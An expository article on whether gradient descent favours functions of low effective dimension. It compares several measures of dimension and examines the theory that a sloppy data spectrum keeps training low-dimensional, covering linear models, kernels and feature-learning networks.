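# Does gradient-based training favour functions of low effective dimension?

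## How training picks one function among many, and how its dimension is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each possible label. To train a network, a programmer chooses a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the correct ones on a set of examples, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the loss is small. Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have far more weights than training examples. Many weight settings then fit the examples perfectly, but the resulting functions can differ greatly on inputs outside the training set. Training ends at one of these settings, and in practice the resulting network tends to generalise, meaning that it also works on new inputs.

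Researchers have not settled why training picks one function among many. One proposal is that gradient descent, the standard training method, favours simple functions, meaning those of low effective dimension. A function, a model or a set of models has low effective dimension if it could vary in thousands or millions of directions but only a few of them matter. The proposal is hard to judge because researchers use "effective dimension" for at least five different counts, and the same function can be low on one and high on another.

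### Gradient descent and implicit bias

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights θ₀, usually random, and repeats a single step:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁)

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η scales the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation than using all the examples but adds some noise.

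That rule has no explicit term for simplicity. Statisticians traditionally add one to the loss, a regularisation term that penalises, say, large weights. But networks seem to generalise well without such a term, as Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, so researchers look for a bias toward simplicity in the training method itself. An implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, without a term in the loss that causes it. A simplicity bias is an implicit bias toward functions that are simple by some stated measure.

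Gradient descent can have an implicit bias even with two weights and one training example. Suppose the example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (−95, 50) all satisfy this equation, as does every other point on a line. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the current error multiplied by (1, 2), so every step is a multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) can therefore move only along the line through the origin in that direction, and they converge to (1, 2). The loss does not reward small weights, but (1, 2) is the smallest solution: its squares add up to 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

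The solution also depends on the starting point. From (4, 0), gradient descent ends at (4.2, 0.4), which is the solution nearest to (4, 0) and not the smallest one. Training never changes the prediction for an input at right angles to the training input, such as (2, −1). A model that started at zero therefore still predicts 0 for that input after training, while one that started at (4, 0) still predicts 8.

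The same holds for linear regression in general. According to Vardi's survey, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point. The survey also shows that rearranging the weights can change which solutions gradient descent favours. If each weight of a linear model is replaced by a product of several weights in a chain (a "diagonal" linear network), the model can still compute exactly the same functions, but in classification tasks gradient descent tends toward sparse solutions, in which most inputs have a coefficient near zero. The bias therefore depends on the algorithm, the arrangement of the weights and the starting point together.

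Initial weights can also affect what real networks learn. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image classifier with SGD at a low learning rate and varied only the scale of the initial random weights. Every version classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly. Accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial scale to 58.6% for the largest, but a standard, well-tuned training recipe closed this gap.

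A preference of this kind need not exclude any functions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls it a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with a high-order polynomial whose penalty grows with the order of each term, so the fit is a straight line if that is enough and curves only as much as the data require. For a neural network trained without an explicit penalty, it is an open problem which penalty, if any, gradient descent implicitly applies.

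### Where the question came from

The modern form of the problem goes back to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks with one hidden layer on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and kept adding hidden units. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero, yet the test error continued to fall as they added more. Textbook theory predicts that test error falls while the network is too small for the task, then rises as the network uses its extra capacity to fit accidents of the sample.

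The three researchers tested whether larger networks did better because they captured something real that smaller ones missed. They trained a very small network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and changed every label that disagreed with its output to match, so that a network of that size could represent the task exactly. Larger networks still did better. The researchers then made 5% of the labels random to make overfitting more likely, but saw no significant amount of it. Replacing SGD with a method that uses all the examples at every step gave almost identical behaviour, which is evidence against SGD's noise as the cause.

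Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that optimisation leads to a solution of low "complexity" in some sense they could not yet name, because most of the perfect fits available to a large network would generalise terribly. As a candidate measure they proposed a norm, meaning an overall size, rather than a dimension. They argued from matrix factorisation, where a network without nonlinearities computes y = Wx with W a product of two matrices. Limiting the number of hidden units limits the rank of W, the number of independent directions that survive multiplication by it. Limiting the size of the two factors limits the trace norm of W, the sum of its singular values (the amounts by which it stretches its principal directions). Rank and trace norm can put matrices in opposite orders. A matrix with singular values 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 has rank 4 and trace norm 1.11, while one with singular values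 1 and 1 has rank 2 and trace norm 2. Neyshabur and colleagues thought the norm was the better guide, partly because low-norm factorisations had often suited real data better than low-rank ones. Effective dimension is partly an attempt to combine the two, by counting directions but giving little weight to the faint ones.

### Five counts of dimension

| Measure | What it describes | What it counts |
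|---|---|---|
| Principal components in prediction space | A set of models | Directions in which their outputs differ |
| Kernel count | A kernel and a data distribution | Patterns the kernel can pick up, faint ones only in part |
| Input directions | One function | Directions in which a change of input can change the output |
| Rank | The weights or hidden layers of one network | Independent directions that pass through |
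| Constrained weight directions | The weights of one network, with its data | Directions in which moving the weights spoils the fit |

**Principal components in prediction space.** A network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, joined into one long list, form a point in prediction space. Networks can be compared there even if their weights have nothing in common. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of these points spreads, ordered from most spread to least. The effective dimension is the number of directions needed to account for most of the spread. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) applied a variant of this method to 151,407 snapshots of networks at various stages of training on CIFAR-10. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the prediction space had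 450,000 dimensions, but three directions preserved 76% of the distances between snapshots, by the paper's measure. A later theoretical paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), set the threshold for effective dimension at 95% of the variance.

This count doesn't measure anything about a single network, which is just one point. If a thousand networks all moved in a straight line from complete uncertainty to the same random labelling of the images, one direction would describe the whole set, even though the function at the end of the line would be as disorderly as possible.

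**The kernel count.** A kernel is a formula K(x, x′) for how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the output for a new input by drawing on the training examples similar to it. For a linear model, the kernel on the training set is the input correlation matrix, the table of average products between examples. A very wide network whose weights hardly move during training also behaves like a kernel method, with a kernel fixed by its initial state (the neural tangent kernel). Any kernel splits into modes. Each mode is a pattern of outputs over the inputs, with an eigenvalue kᵢ that says how strongly the kernel expresses it. The count is

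N(r) = Σ kᵢ / (kᵢ + r)

where r is a cut-off. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trace the idea through work on curve-fitting in the 1970s and Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s. An eigenvalue far above r adds about 1 to the sum and one far below r adds about 0.

For a kernel with eigenvalues 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and a cut-off of r = 0.01, the four terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so the count is about 2.5. A kernel with four eigenvalues of 1 gives 3.96 at the same cut-off. Both kernels have four modes, but the first acts as though it had about two and a half because its eigenvalues fall. The count depends on the cut-off, and for the first kernel it is 1.5 at r = 0.1 and 3.9 at r = 0.0001. It also depends on the convention, since the 95%-of-variance rule gives 2 for the same eigenvalues.

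In ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, kᵢ/(kᵢ + r) is the fraction of mode i that the fit keeps, so the effective dimension is the sum of these fractions. Gradient descent on a kernel model has a similar effect if it is stopped early. After a training time of 1/r, it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−kᵢ/r) of mode i, and for the falling spectrum these fractions add up to 2.7. A short training run therefore has a low effective dimension even without a penalty.

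The kernel count's main weakness as an account of generalisation is that it does not depend on the function to be learned. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels*, define a replacement called the effective span dimension. With the modes ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, it is the smallest number k such that the squared size of the part of the target beyond the first k modes is at most k times the noise variance. For the four falling eigenvalues above, with a noise variance of 0.01 and a target of size 1, the effective span dimension is 1 if the target lies entirely in the top mode and 4 if it lies entirely in the bottom one. The kernel count is 2.5 in both cases. Huang and colleagues prove that the best error any method can guarantee over all targets with an effective span dimension of at most K is proportional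 to K times the noise variance, so the difference between 1 and 4 reflects a difference in how hard the target is to learn.

No kernel is good for learning every function. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) proves a conservation law for kernel regression, under which raising the eigenvalue of one mode makes that mode easier to learn and can only make the others harder. A low kernel count helps when the few strong modes contain the target function.

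**Input directions.** A function may take a thousand inputs but depend on only a few combinations of them. It can then be written as f(x) = g(Ux), where the matrix U reduces the input to k numbers and g can be any function. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives an equivalent condition for smooth functions, which is that the gradient of f with respect to its input always lies in one k-dimensional subspace. Such functions are also called multi-index functions or functions with an active subspace. Of the five counts, this is the only one that depends only on the function and not on the network or kernel that produces it.

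Researchers also measure rank, the number of independent directions in a weight matrix or in the outputs of a hidden layer over a set of examples. Low rank often appears without anyone imposing it. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) describes convergence to sparse or low-rank solutions as common for methods that improve a solution by small local steps. Vardi reports a theorem that, in deep linear classifiers, every weight matrix before the last converges to rank 1 if the loss goes to zero.

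A linear function with a single output depends on only one input direction, that of its coefficients, whatever the rank of its weight matrices. In the setting of that theorem, gradient descent therefore simplifies the weight matrices without changing the number of input directions the function depends on. More generally, if the first weight matrix has rank k, the function depends on at most k input directions, but a function of one input direction can also be computed with full-rank matrices.

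**Constrained weight directions.** The last count measures how many directions in weight space the data constrain. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In the example with two unknowns, the eigenvalues are 5 and 0. Moving the weights along (1, 2) worsens the fit and moving them at right angles to it leaves the fit unchanged, so the data constrain one direction out of two. For a large network, Maddox and colleagues put the Hessian's eigenvalues into the same formula as the kernel count, with a cut-off z in place of r. Other researchers use the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to each change in the weights.

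In a linear model with more weights than examples, n examples can constrain at most n directions, which is one reason the number of weights is so uninformative. But the number of constrained directions depends on how the model is parameterised. Multiplying the weights into a rectified linear hidden unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the Hessian but not the function the network computes. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation.

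### Learning capacity

There is a way to estimate the number of constrained directions without touching the Hessian. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, start from an analogy with physics in which the number of training examples N plays the part of inverse temperature. Heat capacity is the rate at which a material's energy changes with temperature. Learning capacity is, correspondingly, the rate at which the test loss U changes with 1/N:

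C(N) = −N² dU/dN

If the test loss falls as a/N toward some floor, then the learning capacity C equals a. For a well-behaved statistical model with p parameters, all of them constrained, C is p/2. If the Hessian has only K nonzero eigenvalues, C is K/2. In both cases C is half the number of constrained directions, so that number can be estimated from the learning curve.

To measure learning capacity, the team trained 100 networks at each of about fifteen training-set sizes, fitted a smooth curve to the average test loss and took its slope. A fully connected network with 78,902 weights had a learning capacity of about 609 on MNIST, or 0.8% of the number of weights. On CIFAR-10, the percentages were 1.7% and 1.9% for two convolutional networks with 262,238 and 298,542 weights. They were 0.04% and 0.1% for two language models with over thirteen million weights each. Some of the error bars are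 very wide (the MNIST estimate is 609 ± 560), but even their upper ends are a small fraction of the number of weights.

Chen and colleagues also varied the data while holding the network fixed. They drew synthetic inputs whose covariance eigenvalues decayed exponentially, labelled them with a fixed random network, and changed the steepness of the decay. The learning capacity of the 78,902-weight network fell from 1,117 with the gentlest decay to 70 with the steepest. This is what one would expect if the spectrum of the data sets the effective dimension of what a network learns. However, the steeper data also made the task easier, with test accuracy rising from 93.7% to 98.8%, so the result is not clean evidence that the spectrum caused the drop.

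Learning capacity is also limited as an explanation because it is computed from the test loss at different sample sizes, so some relation between the two is built in. In the reported experiments on the image data sets, networks with a smaller capacity had a lower test loss. Capacity was also compared with a Hessian-based count from PAC-Bayes theory (a branch of statistics that bounds test error by how far training moves a model from a prior guess). The rank correlation was 0.99 for the fully connected network but only 0.2, no better than chance, for a small convolutional one.

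### Smoothness and description length

Two other notions of simplicity often stand in for effective dimension. One is smoothness, which researchers usually describe in terms of frequency. Any function is a sum of waves, and a smooth function consists mostly of low-frequency waves. Networks tend to learn these first. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) summarises this "frequency principle": during training, the low-frequency part of the remaining error shrinks much faster than the high-frequency part. The effect is stronger when the network's units are smooth functions and weaker when they have kinks.

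The other measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Wilson sets out a theorem that links this compressed size to generalisation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error exceeds the training error by no more than about √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where C is the compressed size in bits and n is the number of training examples. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. For example, a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits after training on 50,000 examples has, with 95% confidence, a test error at most 26 percentage points above its training error.

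### How the measures disagree

Suppose the function to be learned takes twenty inputs, each +1 or −1, and returns the product of the third and the eleventh. This function is very simple when measured by the number of input directions it depends on, since the other eighteen inputs are irrelevant. (Researchers normally count inputs when the data is binary. Strictly, one direction is enough, because the product of two such numbers a and b equals |a + b| − 1.) The function also has a short description and a low frequency compared with products of more inputs.

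Counting dimension with a kernel gives a different result. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, worked out the modes for the kernels of standard fully connected networks on binary inputs. The modes are products of inputs, and each mode's eigenvalue depends only on how many inputs it multiplies. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so 190 modes share one eigenvalue, and the kernel treats the product of the third and eleventh inputs the same as any other pair. A cut-off low enough to include that pair therefore includes all 190. With r set equal to the shared eigenvalue, each pair contributes one half, so the pairs alone add 95 to the count.

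There are roughly d²/2 pairs of d inputs, or about half a million when d is 1,000, and a method with a fixed neural tangent kernel needs on the order of d² examples to learn the product of two inputs. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary SGD, training both layers of a two-layer network, needs only about d examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The network needs fewer examples because its features change during training, as some hidden units grow in the relevant directions and come to dominate the rest. Researchers call this the feature-learning regime, as opposed to the kernel regime, in which features barely change. With the same architecture and data, a bias toward few input directions can appear in the first regime and be absent in the second.

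Smoothness and dimension are also different properties. Among functions of twenty continuous inputs, sin(50x₁) has a high frequency but depends on only one input direction, while the sum of the squares of all twenty inputs is very smooth but depends on all twenty directions. A method biased toward low frequency would favour the sum of squares, and one biased toward few input directions would favour the sine wave.

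Description length need not agree with either the number of input directions or the frequency. The product of all twenty binary inputs takes one line of code, yet it depends on every input and has the highest frequency possible for a function of twenty binary inputs. A long table of random values indexed by a single input has one input direction but no short description. The claim that training favours "simple" functions therefore means very little without a specified measure, and an experiment that supports it under one measure may provide no evidence about the others.

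### Four positions

Accounts of the bias differ on its source, and often on how to measure it. One view is that it comes from the data, because correlations in real inputs concentrate in a few directions, so gradient descent moves a network's outputs mainly along those, and sets of networks stay low-dimensional in prediction space. Another is that it comes from the dynamics of training. On this view, networks that start from small weights add complexity one step at a time, pausing near saddles (points where the gradient vanishes although some direction still lowers the loss), and so tend to reach a fit of low rank or few input directions before a more complicated one. A third view is that it comes from the architecture, because most weight settings compute functions with short descriptions or low frequency even before training. This idea is related to the volume hypothesis, according to which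 fits that generalise well fill most of the space of all fits. Sceptics deny that there is any general bias toward low dimension. They point out that networks can fit even random labels, and argue that an apparent bias toward simplicity may appear or disappear depending on the activation function, initial weights, optimiser and task.

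## The view that the data's spectrum keeps training low-dimensional

A photograph in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the photographs differ from one another mostly in a few broad ways, such as overall brightness. One view of simplicity bias is that this redundancy keeps training low-dimensional. Mao and colleagues make a detailed case for this view in their 2025 theory paper, and most of the argument can be derived using only linear regression.

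The argument depends on the data through the input correlation matrix K, whose eigenvalues measure how much the data vary along each principal direction. Mao and colleagues plotted these eigenvalues for CIFAR-10 pixels, passages of Wikipedia text and spectrograms of one-second clips of bird sounds. In each case a few eigenvalues were far larger than the others, and the rest were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. The text is weaker evidence than the other two because its features came from BERT, a language model whose own training may have shaped their spectrum.

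Mao and colleagues call data sloppy if the eigenvalues fall roughly geometrically, each a similar fraction of the one before. The word comes from systems biology, where researchers fitting models of protein networks found that they could change many of the constants by orders of magnitude with little effect on the predictions. In those models, the form of the equations limits what the model can predict. That explanation doesn't work for deep networks, because a large enough network can fit any labelling of its training set. Mao and colleagues therefore argue that if training visits only a low-dimensional part of prediction space, the cause must be the task. This doesn't quite follow, because the training method and the initial weights could also be the cause, and both matter in their own theory.

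### Learning one mode at a time

Take n training examples and a linear model with more weights than examples. The inputs form the rows of a matrix X, the predictions are Xw, and the targets are y = Xw\* for some unknown true weights w\*. The residuals r = Xw − y are the errors on the training examples, and the loss is half their average square. Its gradient is Xᵀr/n, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηXᵀr/n and the predictions by −ηXXᵀr/n. Since XXᵀ/n is the input correlation matrix K, the residuals obey

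rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK) rₜ, and therefore rₜ = (I − ηK)ᵗ r₀

The weights have dropped out of the equation. K, the learning rate and the initial errors determine every later error on the training set.

The modes are the eigenvectors of K. A step of gradient descent multiplies the error in mode i by 1 − ηkᵢ, where η is the learning rate and kᵢ is the mode's eigenvalue, and doesn't mix the modes. With η = 0.5, the error halves at every step in a mode with eigenvalue 1, but takes about 138 steps to halve in a mode with eigenvalue 0.01.

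How much a model learns in each mode depends on the target, while the eigenvalue sets only the speed. A model that starts from zero weights has an initial error of −y, so it has to learn exactly the target's component in each mode. If the target has no component in a mode, that mode plays no part in training, even if its eigenvalue is large. The first step changes the weights from zero to ηXᵀy/n, which is η times the input-target correlation (the average of each input multiplied by its target). This moves the predictions in mode i by ηkᵢ times the target's component there. Training therefore begins with patterns that are both prominent in the inputs and relevant to the target.

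Suppose now that the data are sloppy, with kᵢ = exp(−(i−1)c), where the slope c says how steeply the eigenvalues fall. Count a mode as learned by step T if ηkᵢT is at least 1, which means that at most about 37% of its error remains. The number of learned modes is then about

1 + ln(ηT)/c

With η = 0.5 and c = 0.5, this gives 13 modes after 1,000 steps and 18 after 10,000, so ten times as much training adds only about five modes. With c = 0.05, the same increase adds about 46, from 125 to 171. If the spectrum is flat, with every eigenvalue equal to 1, the error in every mode halves at each step, so gradient descent learns no mode before another, and less than 0.1% of the error remains after ten steps.

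Assuming geometric decay favours this view, but many theorists describe real spectra with a power law, in which kᵢ is proportional to 1/iᵃ for some exponent a. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) counts modes in much the same way and shows that under a power law the count grows at most in proportion to (ηT)^(1/a). With a = 2 and a largest eigenvalue of 1, that is about 22 modes at ηT = 500 and 71 at ηT = 5,000. Ten times as much training multiplies the count by about three, whereas under geometric decay it would add a fixed number. A power law therefore limits the number of modes much less in a long training run. The two kinds of decay can be hard to tell apart over a limited range of eigenvalues.

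### The shape of the training manifold

The residual equation describes one training run, but the claim about low dimension in prediction space concerns many. Training many linear models from different random initial weights and recording each model's residuals at every step up to T produces a cloud of points. Mao and colleagues call this cloud the training manifold, and call it a hyper-ribbon if its widths shrink geometrically from one principal direction to the next. The 95%-of-variance rule gives its effective dimension.

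They assume that the initial weights are random with variance σ_w² and that the true weights are random with variance σ\*². With infinitely many runs, the covariance matrix of the cloud splits into three parts:

P = P_target + P_init − P_mean

P_target comes from the path a model would take from zero weights, which is the same for all runs. P_init comes from the differences between the runs' initial weights. P_mean appears because principal component analysis subtracts the average point. P_mean has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which shrinks as 1/T², so it matters little after long training.

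The initialisation part has an exact solution. Added up over the T steps, its eigenvalue for mode i is at most

(σ_w²/η) · min(1, 2ηTkᵢ) / (2 − ηkᵢ)

The eigenvalues are roughly constant across the modes that training has had time to learn. The runs start out furthest apart in the strong modes, but training removes those differences fastest, and the two effects cancel. After about ln(2ηT)/c modes, the eigenvalues begin to fall as steeply as those of the data. Longer training increases this number of modes, so the differences between runs spread over more directions.

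For the target part, the paper has only bounds. Its first lemma says that the eigenvalues λ of P_target satisfy

λ₁₊₂ⱼ / λ₁ < 4ρ⁻²ʲ, where ρ = exp(π² / (2 ln(8k₁/kₙ − 4)))

The proof relies on the fact that P_target solves a Lyapunov equation, a type of matrix equation that control engineers use to approximate a large system with a small one. Solutions of such equations are known to have rapidly falling eigenvalues. The bound decays at the same rate however long training lasts.

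The bound also decays more slowly for sloppier data, because the ratio k₁/kₙ is larger, which brings ρ closer to 1. With 50 examples, the bound falls by about half with each further direction when c = 0.1, but by only 17% when c = 0.5. Sloppier data therefore seem to make this part of the training manifold thicker, although they were expected to make it thinner.

A training path that a few principal components can describe is poor evidence, on its own, that training favours simple functions. Suppose the target has a component of 1 in each of two modes, so that training has to take the predictions from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the two eigenvalues are equal, the predictions move in a straight line and one direction describes the whole path. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, the first mode is learned much faster, so the predictions move almost to (1, 0) before turning toward (1, 1), and the path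 needs two directions. A flat spectrum therefore gives the straightest paths, even though gradient descent then learns all modes at the same rate and favours none of them.

In practice, sloppiness still tends to reduce the dimension. A run that stops early may never reach the bend, since with η = 0.5 the slow mode in the example is less than 10% learned after 20 steps. Sloppier data also make the initialisation part start to fall earlier. In the paper's numerical experiments, the target part typically decays about twice as fast as the first lemma's bound.

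The third lemma puts the two parts together. For roughly the first ln(2ηT)/c directions, the eigenvalues of the combined matrix satisfy

λᵢ/λ₁ ≤ 4ρ^(−(i−1)) + σ_w² / (η‖y‖²)

where ‖y‖² is the squared size of the target. The first term comes from the target and falls geometrically. The second is a floor due to the random initial weights, and it gives way only among the modes that training has not yet learned. The head of the spectrum therefore reflects mainly the target and the tail mainly the initial weights.

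One of the paper's illustrations uses 50 examples, 50 steps, c = 0.2, σ_w² = 0.1 and σ\*² = 2. The target's squared size is about 11, and with η = 0.5 the floor is 1.8% of the largest eigenvalue. The bound falls to about 2% by the nineteenth direction. If the initial weights were as large as the true ones, the floor would be 36% and the lemma would guarantee very little.

### The phase diagram

Mao and colleagues then mapped the dimension of the training manifold against the slope c, the training time T and the ratio σ\*/σ_w of true to initial weight scale. When the true weights are much larger than the initial ones, the dimension is low for most slopes and training times. Once the ratio exceeds about 9, there is a connected region in which the manifold has fewer than three dimensions.

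Even then, a ridge of higher dimension runs across the diagram where log T is proportional to c. The dimension is low on both sides of it. On one side, where the data are very sloppy and training is short, the runs have learned only the strongest modes, so their predictions resemble one another. On the other side, where the spectrum is shallow and training is long, the runs fit the data very well because no mode is too slow to be learned in that time.

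The data keeps the learned function simple only when its spectrum is sloppy. With a shallow spectrum, training learns nearly every mode, and the manifold is low-dimensional because the training paths bend little. Its dimension also depends much more on the initial weights in this case. As σ\*/σ_w falls, the manifold becomes high-dimensional for shallow spectra and long training, because the runs begin in very different parts of prediction space.

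Mao and colleagues place most of their earlier experiments with real networks on the sloppy side, with small initial weights. The theory also fits some exceptions. Networks with highly unusual initial weights did not stay on a low-dimensional manifold, and in the group's 2023 experiments, networks with different training configurations followed more distinct paths when trained on synthetic inputs with a flat spectrum.

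### The assumed target and the stopping time

Although the true weights are assumed to have the same variance in every direction, the target y = Xw\* is concentrated in the strong modes, because its expected squared component in mode i is proportional to kᵢ. The top six modes contain 95% of the target when c = 0.5, and it takes about 60 to contain as much when c = 0.05. Under this assumption, the modes that are learned fastest also contain nearly everything worth learning, so early stopping appears to do little harm.

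Real tasks may not satisfy this assumption. A diagnosis can depend on a faint mark in an X-ray, which accounts for very little of the variation between images. Gradient descent on a linear model would learn that feature late, so stopping early would produce a simple model that is wrong. The first lemma holds without the assumption, because its bound applies to any target. The assumption does affect the height of the floor, and it matters most when inferring "training finds a good fit" from "training stays low-dimensional".

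The time limit matters just as much. In the residual equation, the error in every mode with a nonzero eigenvalue eventually goes to zero. With 50 examples, η = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the last mode takes about 87 billion steps to learn, which is too many in practice. With c = 0.05, it takes 23 steps. The equation therefore implies a severe restriction in the first case and almost none in the second. In both cases it explains which modes are missing when training stops, but not any preference that would remain after the model fits the training targets completely.

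### From linear models to kernels

Networks are usually trained with SGD, whose noise raises the floor in the third lemma only slightly unless the batches are very small. Mao and colleagues treat the noise as a random push at each step, which raises the floor from σ_w²/(η‖y‖²) to (σ_w²/η + η/b)/‖y‖², where b is the batch size. In the illustration above, the floor would rise from 1.81% to 1.85% with batches of 128 examples and to 6.3% with batches of one.

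The spectrum also affects how fast SGD learns and how large a step size it can use. *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (2021) uses "effective dimension" for the index that separates the modes SGD learns quickly from those it learns slowly. With N examples, the error left over from the initial weights falls roughly as 1/N² in the modes before that index and as 1/N in those after it. Valeyre (2026), in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, proved that SGD on a single linear neuron converges only below a critical step size. The effective rank of the inputs (a count of their directions that gives little weight to low-variance ones) controls this value. For inputs with a flat spectrum, the critical step size is inversely proportional to the number of weights. For a power-law spectrum, it shrinks more slowly as weights are added,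 or stops shrinking.

Extending the argument from linear models to models that compute nonlinear functions is a larger step. The argument partly extends through kernel methods, because their residuals obey the same equation when K contains the kernel's similarities between examples instead of plain products. That leaves the question of whether sloppy inputs produce a sloppy kernel matrix. Mao and colleagues cite a result from random matrix theory that they do when the inputs are high-dimensional, because the kernel matrix then closely resembles the input correlation matrix.

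*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) proposes a more detailed rule for rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. Under this rule, each mode is approximately a polynomial in the data's principal directions, and its eigenvalue is the product of the corresponding data eigenvalues times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. The rule is an approximation, not a theorem, but it accurately predicted the modes for several combinations of kernel and data set.

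Under this rule, a kernel can have different eigenvalues for functions that would otherwise share the same one, such as the products of different pairs of inputs. If the variances of twenty real-valued inputs fell geometrically with c = 0.5, the product of the first two inputs would have an eigenvalue about 245 times that of the product of the third and eleventh. A kernel method would learn the product of the first two much sooner, purely because the inputs differ in variance.

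The low dimension can also come at least partly from the architecture, which determines the kernel. With some narrow bell-shaped kernels, for example, the kernel's eigenvalues fall geometrically even when those of the inputs do not. The theory also requires the eigenvalues to fall quickly for every architecture's kernel. For M different kernels, the bound on the joint manifold decays about M times more slowly than for one, and if some of the kernels have slowly falling eigenvalues, the first few directions will capture much less of the variance.

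For networks in the kernel regime, the kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to a small change in the weights. Early results concerned errors on the training set, which are weak evidence about generalisation. Bowman and Montúfar extended these results to the whole input space in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022). They compared a finite network trained on finitely many examples with an ideal one of infinite width and infinite data, in which the error in mode i shrinks as exp(−kᵢt). The two stay close up to a chosen stopping time, so the finite network learns the strong modes first on new inputs as well as on training inputs.

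The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with smooth activation functions, and requires the network's width to grow only in proportion to the number of examples. Its main weakness is how quickly its requirements grow with training time. To guarantee the same accuracy up to time T, the width must grow as T⁴ and the number of examples as T². A mode with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes ten times as long to learn, so extending the guarantee to cover it requires at least 10,000 times the width and 100 times the data. These are sufficient conditions, and real networks may need much less, but the guarantee is strongest for the first few modes and weakens quickly after them. Bowman and Montúfar also measured the kernel's spectrum for one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. Both had a few very large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones.

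In very deep networks, the link between kernel and data can become exact. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, studied fully connected networks with activation functions such as tanh and sine, in the limit of infinite width followed by infinite depth. At one critical setting of the initial weights and biases, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlations between the network's outputs for different inputs, which depend on the correlations between the inputs. The network then learns the principal patterns of the data set fastest. With most other settings, it loses the information that distinguishes its inputs before the last layer.

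The most direct test of whether the data's spectrum keeps training low-dimensional comes from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found that the kernel matrix of such a model has two groups of eigenvalues. The large ones correspond to global features of the images, and the small ones to details of the noise added to individual training images. In the kernel regime, a model trained for a given time has learned mainly the components with eigenvalues above a cut-off, which falls as training continues. The model therefore learns to produce new images long before it begins to reproduce its training set.

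They then deliberately altered the spectrum. Truncating the kernel matrix at different ranks moved the model between generalising and memorising, and a penalty aimed at the small eigenvalues suppressed memorisation in U-Nets (a standard image architecture) whose features did change during training. This is better evidence than a correlation between spectra and outcomes. However, the second group of eigenvalues exists because diffusion training shows each image many times with different noise, so it reflects the training procedure as well as the images.

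### Networks whose features change

Outside the kernel regime, the matrix K changes during training, in a way that partly depends on the target. The simplest example is a two-layer linear network. It can compute only linear functions, but its learning dynamics are nonlinear because its weight matrices are multiplied together. In *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) trained such a network from very small weights on inputs with one strong direction and many equally weak ones.

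In the main simulation, the strong direction had 21 times the variance of the others but accounted for only 9% of the squared length of the true coefficients. The input-target correlation is the coefficients multiplied by the variances, so about 98% of its squared length lay along the strong direction. The network's weights first grew along this correlation, then turned sharply toward the true coefficients. The network therefore learned the strong direction first, even though the target depended little on it. If all directions have equal variance, the correlation already points toward the true coefficients and the correction phase disappears.

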